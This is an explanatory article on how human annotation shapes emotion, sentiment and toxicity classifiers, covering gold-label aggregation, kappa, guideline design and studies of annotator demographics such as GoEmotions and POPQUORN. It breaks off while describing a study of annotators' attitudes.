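# Annotator bias and demographic gaps in emotion, sentiment and toxicity datasets, and their effect on classifier fairness

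## How a text classifier is built from human labels

A text classifier is a computer program that takes a piece of writing and returns a category or a score. Emotion classifiers name feelings, such as joy or anger. Sentiment classifiers label a text as positive, negative or neutral, and toxicity classifiers score how abusive it is. Most classifiers learn from examples. People called annotators label several thousand texts, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs come close to those labels. The single label that a dataset treats as correct for a text is its gold label. Since the program's outputs are fitted only to these labels, it matters who assigned them and which texts those people saw.

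### Outputs and uses

*Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020) lists the common outputs of a sentiment classifier: a positive, negative or neutral label, a predicted star rating, or a number between 0 and 1 for how positive the text is. Emotion classifiers vary more, because researchers disagree about how many emotions to distinguish. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) uses 27 emotions plus a neutral category for English Reddit comments. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) uses six emotions for texts in 28 languages, and its annotators rated the strength of each from 0 (absent) to 3 (high). In both datasets, a text can have several emotion labels.

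The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably drive someone out of the discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Publishers use the scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators review posts, or let readers filter out abuse. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day and found 241 research papers that use or study it. Social scientists used it to measure the tone of online debate in 50 of these papers. Developers used it to filter toxic text out of language models' training data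 in 29 papers and to evaluate language models in 61.

Companies run sentiment classifiers over reviews and posts to learn what their customers think, but the results can mislead. In an invented example from Thelwall's *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (2018), a firm finds that 50% of women's reviews are positive, compared with 40% of men's. Women may like the product more, or the classifier may be better at detecting approval in women's reviews. Public-opinion research has the same weakness because it also adds up thousands of automatic judgements. Mohammad cites studies of tweets about Ebola and about 30 events of 2010, including the Oscars. Mental-health work uses the same tools and platforms; Demszky and colleagues mention empathetic chatbots and research on depression that uses Reddit posts.

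### From a Reddit comment to a gold label

One comment in GoEmotions runs: "This caught me off guard for real. I'm actually off my bed laughing." Its labels are surprise and amusement.

Demszky and colleagues started from an archive of Reddit comments from 2005 to January 2019 and kept English comments from forums with at least 10,000 of them. They removed forums with a lot of adult content and profanity, and comments with fewer than 3 or more than 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks). To balance the emotions before the main annotation began, they trained a rough classifier on a pilot batch of 2,200 labelled comments and used its predictions to remove some of the comments expressing the most common emotions. They then sampled at random from the remaining 315,000 comments, which came from 482 forums.

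The annotators worked from written guidelines that defined each emotion and gave a few examples. Their task was to identify what the writer expressed, which had to be specified because a feeling in a text can also belong to the reader or somebody else. In Mohammad's example, a sentence about Jamie gushing over a television episode shows that Jamie liked it, but not whether the writer did. Annotators could select several emotions, but only where they felt reasonably confident, and were told to choose neutral if they were unsure. They saw only the text, without the author's name or the forum it came from.

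The annotators were 82 native English speakers from India. Three of them labelled each comment. If they did not agree on any emotion, two more annotators labelled it.

The annotators' answers are then merged into one gold label, a step called aggregation. The usual method is a majority vote. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) also describes averaging and a ruling by an expert. Suppose all three annotators ticked amusement for the laughing comment, two ticked surprise and one ticked joy. For training, Demszky and colleagues kept every emotion that at least two annotators chose, so amusement and surprise stay and joy is removed. This rule is a majority vote when there are three annotators but is looser when there are five, since two votes are still enough. About 7% of the comments were left without a label and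 excluded from the training data, but the published dataset still contains them, along with every annotator's own answers.

Other datasets use different rules. Muhammad and colleagues also require at least two annotators to detect an emotion, but the average of all the strength ratings must exceed 0.5 as well. If five annotators rate anger at 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.4 and the text does not count as angry. If one of the 1s were a 2, the average would be 0.6 and the text would count as angry. For one of its toxicity datasets, Jigsaw kept the share of people who rated each comment toxic. It showed each comment to between 3 and 10 people, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, so that a classifier could learn the probability that an individual finds the comment toxic. If seven out of ten people rate a comment toxic, the classifier's target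 for that comment is 0.7.

Training can then begin. Demszky and colleagues split their comments at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. They started from BERT, a language model that had already picked up general patterns of English from Wikipedia and a large collection of books. For each of the 28 categories the model outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1. The gold label *y* is 1 if the category applies and 0 if it does not. Training pushes down the loss, a penalty that for one category of one comment equals

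−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

If the gold label includes amusement, the penalty is about 0.1 when the model gives amusement a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives 0.1 (using natural logarithms). One of the three annotators in the example above ticked joy, but *y* for joy is still 0, as if nobody had ticked it. The formula also has no term for the annotator's age or gender.

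Researchers test the model by running it on the comments they held back and comparing its output with the gold labels. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the gold labels, recall is the share of the gold labels that the model finds, and the F1 score combines the two. Because the held-back labels come from the same annotators and the same aggregation rule as the training labels, a high score means that the model agrees with these annotators. If they all misread an American slang term in the same way, a model that repeats the misreading will score better than one that gets the slang right. Hartmann and colleagues raise this problem for toxicity benchmarks, whose labels often descend from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Agreement between Perspective and such a benchmark is evidence that Perspective follows the scheme, but not that the scheme captures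 toxicity.

A classifier produces a score, which a moderator must then turn into a decision. Researchers using Perspective often picked a threshold such as 0.7 and counted everything above it as toxic, in many cases without reporting the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues also warn against reading the score as the share of people who would object. Jigsaw normalised the score on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike real comment sections.

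### A hotel review, labelled by its writer

Researchers do not have to pay annotators to label reviews, because the reviewer has already given a rating. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan automatically extracted the star ratings from film reviews and converted them to positive, neutral or negative, so they did not need to label anything by hand.

Thelwall collected TripAdvisor hotel reviews by people in the United Kingdom and used each reviewer's own rating, from one to five, as the gold label, so no annotator read the text. Thelwall inferred gender from first names, keeping only names of at least four letters that belonged to one gender in at least 90% of cases in the 1990 US census. This filter discarded about 70% of the data. From the rest, Thelwall drew equal numbers of reviews by men and by women, and equal numbers at each rating level. The program trained on nine tenths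 of each set and predicted the ratings in the remaining tenth, and the process was repeated until it had predicted the ratings in every tenth.

Jane's four points are a self-reported label, one that the writer of the text provides. The GoEmotions annotators gave third-party labels. The advantage of a self-reported label is that nobody has to guess how someone else feels. But Jane's rating measures something slightly different from the sentiment of her text, because it covers the whole stay, while the text may dwell on the tiny room. Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Fault of Our Stars*, give the example of a five-star review of a tourist attraction that reads "Beautiful gardens, but overpriced and overcrowded".

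Researchers also have to decide which ratings count as positive, neutral or negative. Abaiyan and colleagues follow a common convention in which one or two stars are negative, three are neutral, and four or five are positive, so Jane's review would be positive. Fazzolari, Cozza and colleagues (2017), in *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews*, used scores out of ten from the website Booking. They treated scores above 8 as positive and below 4 as negative, and discarded the rest. Jane's rating, doubled to an 8, would have been discarded. They then read the remaining reviews to check that each text fitted its score, so the labelling still involved people other than the reviewers.

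### Annotator, writer and person mentioned

In an invented example, a 25-year-old man writes "The old lady at reception was useless" about a woman of perhaps 70, and a 40-year-old woman annotates the comment as toxic or not toxic. A complaint about bias can concern the gender or age of any of these three people. It may be about whether a younger annotator would have chosen another label, whether the classifier misjudges comments by young men more often than comments by older women, or whether its score would change if the comment said "young lady". Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

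Documentation standards distinguish some of the roles people have in a dataset. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) has separate headings for the demographics of language users and of annotators, but none for the people mentioned in the texts. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the gender of the speaker, the person addressed and the person discussed, but does not cover annotators.

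A dataset can be balanced in one role and skewed in another because different processes select the people in each role. Recruitment determines who annotates, a website's membership determines who writes, and the topics of conversation determine who is mentioned. Dinan and colleagues' Yelp reviews include about a million examples by men and a million by women, but their Wikipedia data, which they sorted by the person described, has about ten million examples about men and one million about women. Thelwall's hotel reviews have equal numbers of male and female writers by design, but this does not balance the genders of the receptionists and waiters they mention.

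A dataset has a demographic gap when a group is absent or under-represented, or when there is no record of whether the group is there. GoEmotions has a different gap for its annotators, its writers and the people mentioned in its comments. The annotators all come from one country. Reddit's users lean young and male, as Demszky and colleagues acknowledge. In the published comments, a placeholder replaces personal names, but the annotators saw the names, so nobody can tell from the published text whether a woman's name swayed their judgement.

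### The argument in five premises

The case against such datasets runs as follows.

1. Many of these texts have no single right label. Two careful readers can take the same comment as angry or as joking, and both readings are defensible. Disagreement of this sort is label variation.
2. Labels depend on who gives them. Some annotators, or groups of annotators, label differently from others in a systematic way that random slips do not explain. This is annotator bias.
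3. Datasets do not record or balance who the annotators were.
4. The texts come from unrepresentative places. A few websites supply most of them, and the classifier then has to work on other kinds of text. Such a mismatch is domain skew.
5. Classifiers turn all this into unequal errors. They are wrong about one group more often than about another, and the difference is the error gap.

Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that subjective tasks often lack one right answer, that an annotator's background and experience influence how they read a text, and that most datasets release only the merged labels. Thelwall expects a learning algorithm to work best for the kinds of people its training data represent best, so unrepresentative texts would lead to more errors for some groups than for others.

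Each premise can be false on its own. People might often disagree about what is toxic without men and women, or young and old, differing systematically, in which case not recording the annotators' gender and age would do little harm. Unrepresentative texts could produce an error gap even if everyone accepted the labels, for instance because the training data contains few of the idioms older writers use. An error gap could also arise with a perfectly balanced dataset because, as Thelwall points out, one group may express its feelings more explicitly and so be easier to classify.

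The argument rests on the premise that many texts have no single correct label, but researchers need gold labels to count a classifier's errors. If the gold label is a majority vote, the error gap between two groups measures how much more often the classifier's output differs from the majority label for one group than for the other, but not whether the majority label was right.

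## What counts as a correct label

Whether a text has a single correct label depends on what the label is meant to record. It can record what the writer felt, what a reader perceives, or whether the text breaks a written rule, and the same text can get a different label under each definition.

### Writer, reader and rule

In a critique of the GoEmotions dataset, the data-labelling company Surge AI cited the comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite.", which the dataset labels as love. The writer was presumably annoyed, but a reader who misses the sarcasm sees delight. An ordinary policy against abuse would allow the comment, since it only complains about food.

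The correct label can depend on whether it is meant to record what the writer felt, how a reader interprets the text, or whether the text breaks a policy. Suppose someone replies "I'm fine" after a terrible week. The writer may be miserable, but a stranger who sees only those two words has little reason to choose any label except neutral. Or suppose a gay man affectionately greets a friend with a word that other people use to insult gay men. A bystander may find the greeting offensive, and a moderator would find that it breaks a policy that bans the word but not one that bans attacks on gay people.

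The number of right answers depends on whether the label records the writer's feeling, a reader's perception or the application of a rule. A writer felt something in particular, even if it was a mixture and nobody else knows it, but the text often contains too little to identify it. Two annotators may therefore make sensible guesses that differ, and one of them can still be wrong about the writer. Readers' perceptions can have several right answers almost by definition, because a person who finds a joke offensive cannot be mistaken about finding it offensive, and the next reader may honestly not mind it. A rule gives one right answer where it is clear and leaves annotators to their own judgement where it has gaps.

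Datasets often mix these questions. The GoEmotions annotators guessed what writers felt, so "love" is the wrong label for the burger comment, even if the annotators sincerely perceived love in it. Annotators who apply Perspective API's definition of toxicity have to predict whether a comment would drive other people away, although the definition looks like a rule. Researchers have compared self-reported labels with third-party ones, for example on posts from the peer-support app TalkLife.

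Even labels with the same name can differ in meaning. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained one language model with a separate output for each of three datasets, GoEmotions, BRIGHTER and XED (film subtitles), and ran it on 2,765 texts from BRIGHTER. The output trained on BRIGHTER marked 70.8% of the texts as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions marked 7.6%. Yet both ranked the texts in nearly the same order from least to most fearful (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is identical order). The two outputs differ mostly in how fearful a text must be to get the label, and much of that difference comes from how common the fear label was in each dataset.

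Surprise is a worse case, because classifiers trained on XED and BRIGHTER ranked the texts so differently (a correlation of 0.33) that no change of threshold could reconcile them. When Öhman and Koufakou compared two outside collections of tweets, classifiers trained on these two datasets gave opposite results for which collection contained more surprise. The datasets also contain different texts, so we cannot attribute the disagreement entirely to the annotators' instructions. Still, if a company measures surprise among its customers, the result will depend partly on which dataset it chose.

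### Descriptive and prescriptive guidelines

Dataset creators can decide in advance how to handle differences of opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Descriptive guidelines invite annotators to give their own views, as in a survey, so the labels record readers' perceptions. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard that annotators apply whether or not they share it, so the labels record judgements about a rule.

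The argument for descriptive guidelines is that, for questions such as offensiveness, people's reactions are what should be measured. Their answers show which texts people disagree about. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey in eight countries where people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. A platform could also use such answers to estimate how many of its users would accept a moderation decision. This only works if the annotators resemble the population of interest, and capturing a representative range of views takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. Most datasets have three to five, so the argument supports descriptive annotation in principle more than it supports the existing datasets.

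Prescriptive guidelines suit a platform that has to treat similar cases the same way. Its classifier should apply its content policy, not the personal views of whoever labelled the training data. Published guidelines also give outsiders something to inspect and challenge. Disagreement helps with quality control, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and someone can fix either problem. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) also has annotators record which guideline they applied to each text, so that others can see the reason for each label.

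Whoever chooses the standard for a correct label may leave out the people it affects most. Standards also change. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) point out in *Web(er) of Hate* that Meta and X have both revised their policies on transphobic speech, so a label that correctly applied an old policy may be wrong under the new one. Of the 135 hate-speech datasets they surveyed, 23 report no definition of hate speech, which makes it hard to say what would count as an error in those datasets.

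Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better. They object mainly to datasets that follow neither, and they place two of the 11 abuse datasets they reviewed in this group. In one of them, annotators received a definition of hate speech that depended partly on the intent they perceived, so the labels are neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

### Kappa

Researchers usually judge labels by how often annotators agree. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 comments and each mark 10 as toxic, but only 5 comments are marked toxic by both. They also agree that 85 are not toxic, so their raw agreement is 0.90.

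That sounds impressive, but most comments are harmless and two people marking 10 comments at random would agree on most of them too. Both would say "toxic" with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would say "not toxic" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually achieved:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

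A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

A low kappa can simply mean that a category is rare. If the two annotators had each marked 50 comments as toxic and agreed on 45 of them, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an extreme example in which one annotator marks a single post out of 100 as hate speech and the other marks none. They agree on 99 posts, but their kappa is 0.

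A low kappa doesn't show why annotators disagree. They may be careless or hold different views, the instructions may be vague, or the texts may be ambiguous. A longer list of labels also tends to lower agreement, according to *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). Röttger and colleagues add that the meaning of kappa depends on the kind of guidelines used. If annotators were supposed to follow one standard, a low value may indicate a problem with the annotators or the guidelines. If they were giving their own opinions, it is at best a measure of how subjective the task is.

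When a category is not very rare, a low kappa means that one annotator's label poorly predicts another's, so three other annotators could easily have produced a different gold label.

A high kappa doesn't prove that labels are correct either, because annotators who share a misunderstanding can agree on the wrong label. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that agreement is evidence that a measurement can be repeated (reliability), but not that it captures the right thing (validity).

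### Can better guidelines remove disagreement?

Some researchers would say that much disagreement between annotators is error rather than a difference in reading, and there is good evidence for this. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* cites a comparison of four crowdsourcing platforms in which about half the participants failed at least one attention check, a question that catches people who are not reading properly. On the worst platform, 72.9% failed at least one. These rates make it hard to treat every odd label as a perspective, although failing a check doesn't mean that a participant mislabelled half the texts.

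The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women, and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members. The experiment measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

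| Group | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Röttger and colleagues chose only hard cases, tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Detailed guidelines still removed most of the disagreement. A short definition, which is all that many annotators get, did not reduce it.

Members of the descriptive group gave the opinions the researchers requested, so the experiment does not show that they made mistakes. The guidelines replaced 20 opinions with one standard, and different guidelines could presumably have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

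Discussion between annotators can also make agreement harder to interpret. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, eight people who knew Myanmar's politics well labelled posts in pairs over four days and talked through their disagreements. Average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. Agreement can rise because discussion clears up misunderstandings or because one annotator learns to defer to the other, and the percentage doesn't show which happened.

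Annotators for HateXplain, a dataset of social-media posts, labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that they disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test data, they disagreed on 67.9% of the posts with the gold label offensive, 50.5% of the hateful ones and 35.5% of the normal ones. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, every annotator chose either hateful or offensive, so they all saw something wrong with the post but differed over how bad it was. Inattention alone would probably scatter the labels more widely. However, a vague definition of the border between hateful and offensive could also produce this pattern, in which case a clearer guideline would reduce the disagreement.

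### GoEmotions

GoEmotions has 58,009 comments, 82 annotators and 28 categories. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives its kappa as 0.27 and describes this as low. Demszky and colleagues calculated kappa for each emotion by drawing two annotators' answers at random for every comment. The unweighted average of their 27 values is 0.29, but the values range from 0.75 for gratitude to 0.10 for grief, with love at 0.56 and nervousness at 0.14. People usually express gratitude with a word like "thanks". Grief and nervousness have fewer such markers, and Demszky and colleagues suggest that readers may need more context to recognise them.

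These figures exclude boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness. The researchers dropped those labels during two pilot rounds with about 5,000 comments because annotators rarely chose them or could not agree on them.

A kappa of 0.27 is compatible with the finding by Demszky and colleagues that at least two annotators shared a label on 94% of the comments, because that takes only one matching pair among three to five people. At least three people shared a label on only 31%. Kappa also ignores how close two answers are. If one annotator picks anger and another picks annoyance, they disagree on both emotions, although the two labels tend to go together in the ratings and differ mainly in intensity. Some of the disagreement is therefore about degree, as with fear in the comparison by Öhman and Koufakou.

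Annotators also used the neutral label when they were unsure, so "I'm fine" and an incomprehensible joke can end up in the same category as a plain statement of fact.

Demszky and colleagues say that the annotators came from India but do not give their ages, genders or more exact place of residence. Belay and colleagues found that the work was unevenly spread, with individuals labelling anywhere from 3 to 4,800 comments when equal shares would have been more than 2,100 each. Demszky and colleagues defend using Indian annotators for Reddit, a largely American website, by citing a study in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. That study was about tone of voice, so it offers little reassurance about Reddit slang.

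The dispute over how many labels are wrong centres on slang. The Next Web (2022) reported in July on a critique by Surge AI, which had asked its own workers whether the original emotion labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate. Surge AI's workers found strong errors in 308. Its examples include "hell yeah my brother" labelled as annoyance and "Hi dying, I'm dad!" labelled as neutral. The company blames the annotators' unfamiliarity with American English and the lack of context. One comment, "his traps hide the fucking sun", makes sense only to a reader who knows it comes from a bodybuilding forum, where "traps" are the trapezius muscles.

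Many of these labels are clearly wrong, given that the question was what the writer expressed. The overall error figure is less certain. With 1,000 random comments, the sampling error is only about three percentage points either way, so the main doubt is about how the comments were judged. Surge AI does not report how many workers judged each comment or how often they agreed, and it sells labelling services that compete with the kind of work it criticises. Its explanations for the errors are also guesses. "These 2 are repulsive little kids" is labelled approval, which a reader can recognise as a mistake without knowing American slang. Testing whether nationality matters would require giving Indian and American annotators the same comments under the same conditions.

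Demszky and colleagues tested the quality of their labels by splitting each comment's ratings into two random halves and looking for combinations of emotions that varied together in both. They found 27, as many as there are emotions, so the annotators did distinguish the categories. But both halves came from the same pool of annotators, so if most of them read "hell yeah" as annoyance, their agreement would still count as evidence of quality.

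### Separating errors from label variation

One way to find careless labels is to have the same annotator label an item twice. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends this check because, even on a matter of taste, a person should give roughly the same answer both times. The VariErr dataset builds on a similar idea.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators with training in linguistics labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation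 for it.

By this test, 129 of the 878 labels, or about 15%, were errors. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed them, agreement on a measure similar to kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Each pair of statements still had 1.5 labels on average, so a good deal of disagreement remained. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs that earlier annotators disagreed about, and an ordinary dataset would probably show less disagreement.

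The definition of an error is debatable. One pair combines the statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the question of whether it can cost as much as $5. An annotator labeled the pair a contradiction, then rejected their own explanation in the second round. The label therefore counts as an error, although two of the three other annotators accepted the explanation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a test based on the other annotators' votes, which left 642 labels and an agreement of 0.69.

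A more serious limit for a dataset like GoEmotions is that asking people to check their own work catches slips and changes of mind, but not lasting misunderstandings. An annotator who does not know what "bae" means will probably approve the same wrong label a month later, and so will colleagues who do not know the word.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed VariErr with a statistical model that separates several sources of disagreement: the difficulty of the text, an annotator's stable habits, momentary slips, and differences in what annotators take the right answer to be. For the last of these they write

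μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

where μⱼ is the shared reading of text j and δᵢⱼ is how far annotator i's own reading departs from it. If δ is close to zero for everyone, there is one right answer and the rest is error. If it is large and stable, a single gold label misrepresents what people think.

The results depend heavily on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between texts (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, errors varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between texts (0.05). Annotators departed from the consensus far more often on ambiguous texts, but they were less likely to reject their own labels on those texts, and those who disagreed with the majority mostly stood by their labels.

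Chew and colleagues conclude that several personal truths describe the task better than one shared truth, but they call this evidence, not proof. The study had only four annotators. Some pairs of annotators consistently accepted each other's explanations more than other pairs did, which could reflect a shared outlook or a shared shortcut. An annotator who rejects many of their own labels may simply be more self-critical.

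*EVADE* (2025) extends this work by using language models to write and check the explanations for the same 500 pairs, which would make the procedure much cheaper. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compare answers from AI systems. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Comparing answers and natural language inference are different tasks from emotion or toxicity labelling, so the proportions may not carry over. They still make it likely that carelessness explains some disagreement but not all of it.

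Differences in labels also need not match differences in annotators' demographics. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examines a task in which annotators name the unstated link between two pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. People often read these links differently, but researchers have not connected those differences to demographics, whereas they have for toxicity and hate speech.

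## How far labels depend on who the annotator is

The second premise of the argument is that labels depend on who gives them. Suppose three annotators label the comment "The old lady at reception was useless" as toxic. Ruth's label reflects her personal severity, since she marks half of everything she reads as toxic. Karl's reflects a group difference, since he is 70 and people his age may be more likely to take "old lady" as an insult. Mia's reflects an attitude she could hold at any age, that casual insults do real harm.

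Each problem needs a different remedy. Hiring more annotators of any kind reduces the effect of Ruth's severity, but it doesn't help with Karl's age group if the recruitment site has hardly any users over 65. Recording everyone's age would help with Karl but not with Mia, because only a questionnaire can detect her belief.

### POPQUORN

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people and published them as the POPQUORN dataset. The crowdsourcing site Prolific supplied samples of annotators that matched the US population in sex, age and race. The four tasks were rating how offensive Reddit comments are, rating how polite emails are, rewriting emails to make them politer, and answering questions about a passage.

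For the offensiveness task, 262 people each rated about 50 comments on a scale from 1 to 5, producing 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments. Pei and Jurgens chose many borderline comments because they expected annotators' backgrounds to matter most there. They used a regression to estimate how much each trait raises or lowers the rating of the same comment when the other traits stay the same.

Men and women gave comments almost the same offensiveness ratings. Compared with the youngest adults, annotators aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher, and those aged 25 to 29 gave ratings 0.19 points lower. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators gave ratings 0.18 points higher, and white annotators gave ratings 0.10 points lower. These age and race differences were statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings,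 but it did in the politeness task, where people with a college degree rated emails 0.15 points less polite than people who had only finished high school.

Pei and Jurgens regard differences between annotator groups on subjective tasks as valid differences in view. Their question-answering task gives reason for some caution, because background predicted performance even though the passage settles the answer. People with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people with a high-school education. Skill, care or practice with tests must explain that gap, and could also explain part of a gap in ratings.

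Differences in the number of annotators per group could largely explain another of Pei and Jurgens's findings. White annotators' average ratings of the Reddit comments had a correlation of 0.66 with offensiveness scores from an earlier project, Ruddit, compared with about 0.4 for Black and for Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that Ruddit's annotators were probably mostly white. But each comment averaged about nine ratings, so a sample that mirrors the US population would typically give it about six white annotators and one Black annotator, and an average of six ratings contains much less noise than a single rating. Agreement in the dataset was 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. If we take that as the reliability of one rating, going from six annotators to one would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42, even if both groups had identical views.

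### A personal baseline for each annotator

The regression by Pei and Jurgens allowed for differences between comments but not between individual annotators. It therefore treated 50 ratings by one strict 62-year-old as 50 separate pieces of evidence that people in their early sixties are strict.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the regression with a separate baseline for each annotator, which accounts for how severely that person rates overall. The table compares the results with and without these baselines for three of the groups. The standard error measures an estimate's uncertainty, and a p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

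| Comparison | Difference without baselines (standard error) | p | Difference with baselines (standard error) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | +0.18 (0.04) | 0.00004 | +0.19 (0.16) | 0.24 |
| Ages 60–64 and over 65 | +0.20 (0.05) | 0.0001 | +0.19 (0.18) | 0.29 |
| Ages 25–29 and over 65 | −0.30 (0.04) | below 0.000001 | −0.30 (0.16) | 0.06 |

The estimated differences barely changed, but their standard errors grew about three and a half times, and no effect remained statistically significant. The group differences in POPQUORN are therefore unproven, though they may still exist. Dividing 262 people into ten age bands leaves about 26 per band, too few to estimate each band's average precisely. The data are compatible with no difference between people in their late twenties and people over 65, but also with a difference of 0.6 points.

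The change in the standard errors also gives a rough idea of how much an annotator's severity affects their ratings. Under the usual formula for repeated measurements, an increase this large with 50 ratings per person implies that about a quarter of the variation between ratings of the same comment comes from stable differences between annotators.

Maurer and colleagues then ran a much larger analysis of four datasets with offensive or hateful language. Besides annotators' traits, they included properties of the texts, such as the number of slurs, and combinations of traits and text properties. In POPQUORN, this gave 455 possible effects. To limit false positives, they used a method that pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, and kept an effect only if its 90% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 90% probability, according to the model) excluded zero.

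Maurer and colleagues found no annotator trait that had an effect on its own in POPQUORN or in Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset of social-media comments from which they used the ratings of 1,385 annotators. Most of the effects they did find came from properties of the text, such as the number of negative words. They describe their approach as quite conservative, so it could easily have missed a modest but real difference between groups.

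### When a trait matters only for some texts

Two combinations did survive in POPQUORN. One pairs the annotator's age with the number of hateful words in a comment, which Maurer and colleagues counted using four lexicons. This number had little effect on young annotators' ratings, but the effect grew with age.

An effect of age combined with hateful wording can remain even when a simple age difference does not, because everyone rated comments both with and without hateful words. Comparing one person's ratings of both kinds cancels out how severely that person rates overall. If Karl rates everything a point too high, the difference between his ratings of a slur and a film review stays the same.

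The result is less secure than it sounds. Annotators probably also differ in how strongly they react to slurs, but the model gave each of them only a personal starting level, not a personal sensitivity to hateful words. Each rating from a few older people who react very strongly could therefore count as separate evidence, much as ratings from strict people did in the original POPQUORN analysis. Maurer and colleagues considered adding personal sensitivities, but the computation was infeasible.

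In Measuring Hate Speech, the effect of age depended on annotators' politics. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Much of the age difference cancels out when ratings are averaged across all annotators, so looking at age alone would make it seem irrelevant.

At least one of the surviving combinations has no social meaning. Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues inspected the data and found that, by coincidence, more Hindu annotators had received such comments, and they tended to rate them as not hateful. When annotators label different texts, chance differences in which texts they receive can look like cultural differences.

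### Attitudes

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured what annotators believe as well as who they are. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five were racist towards Black people, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Five were in African American English, a dialect that classifiers often wrongly flag as toxic, and the other five contained swearwords but no slurs. The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes, including empathy, support for unrestricted speech and racist beliefs, which here meant denying racial inequality or resenting minorities.

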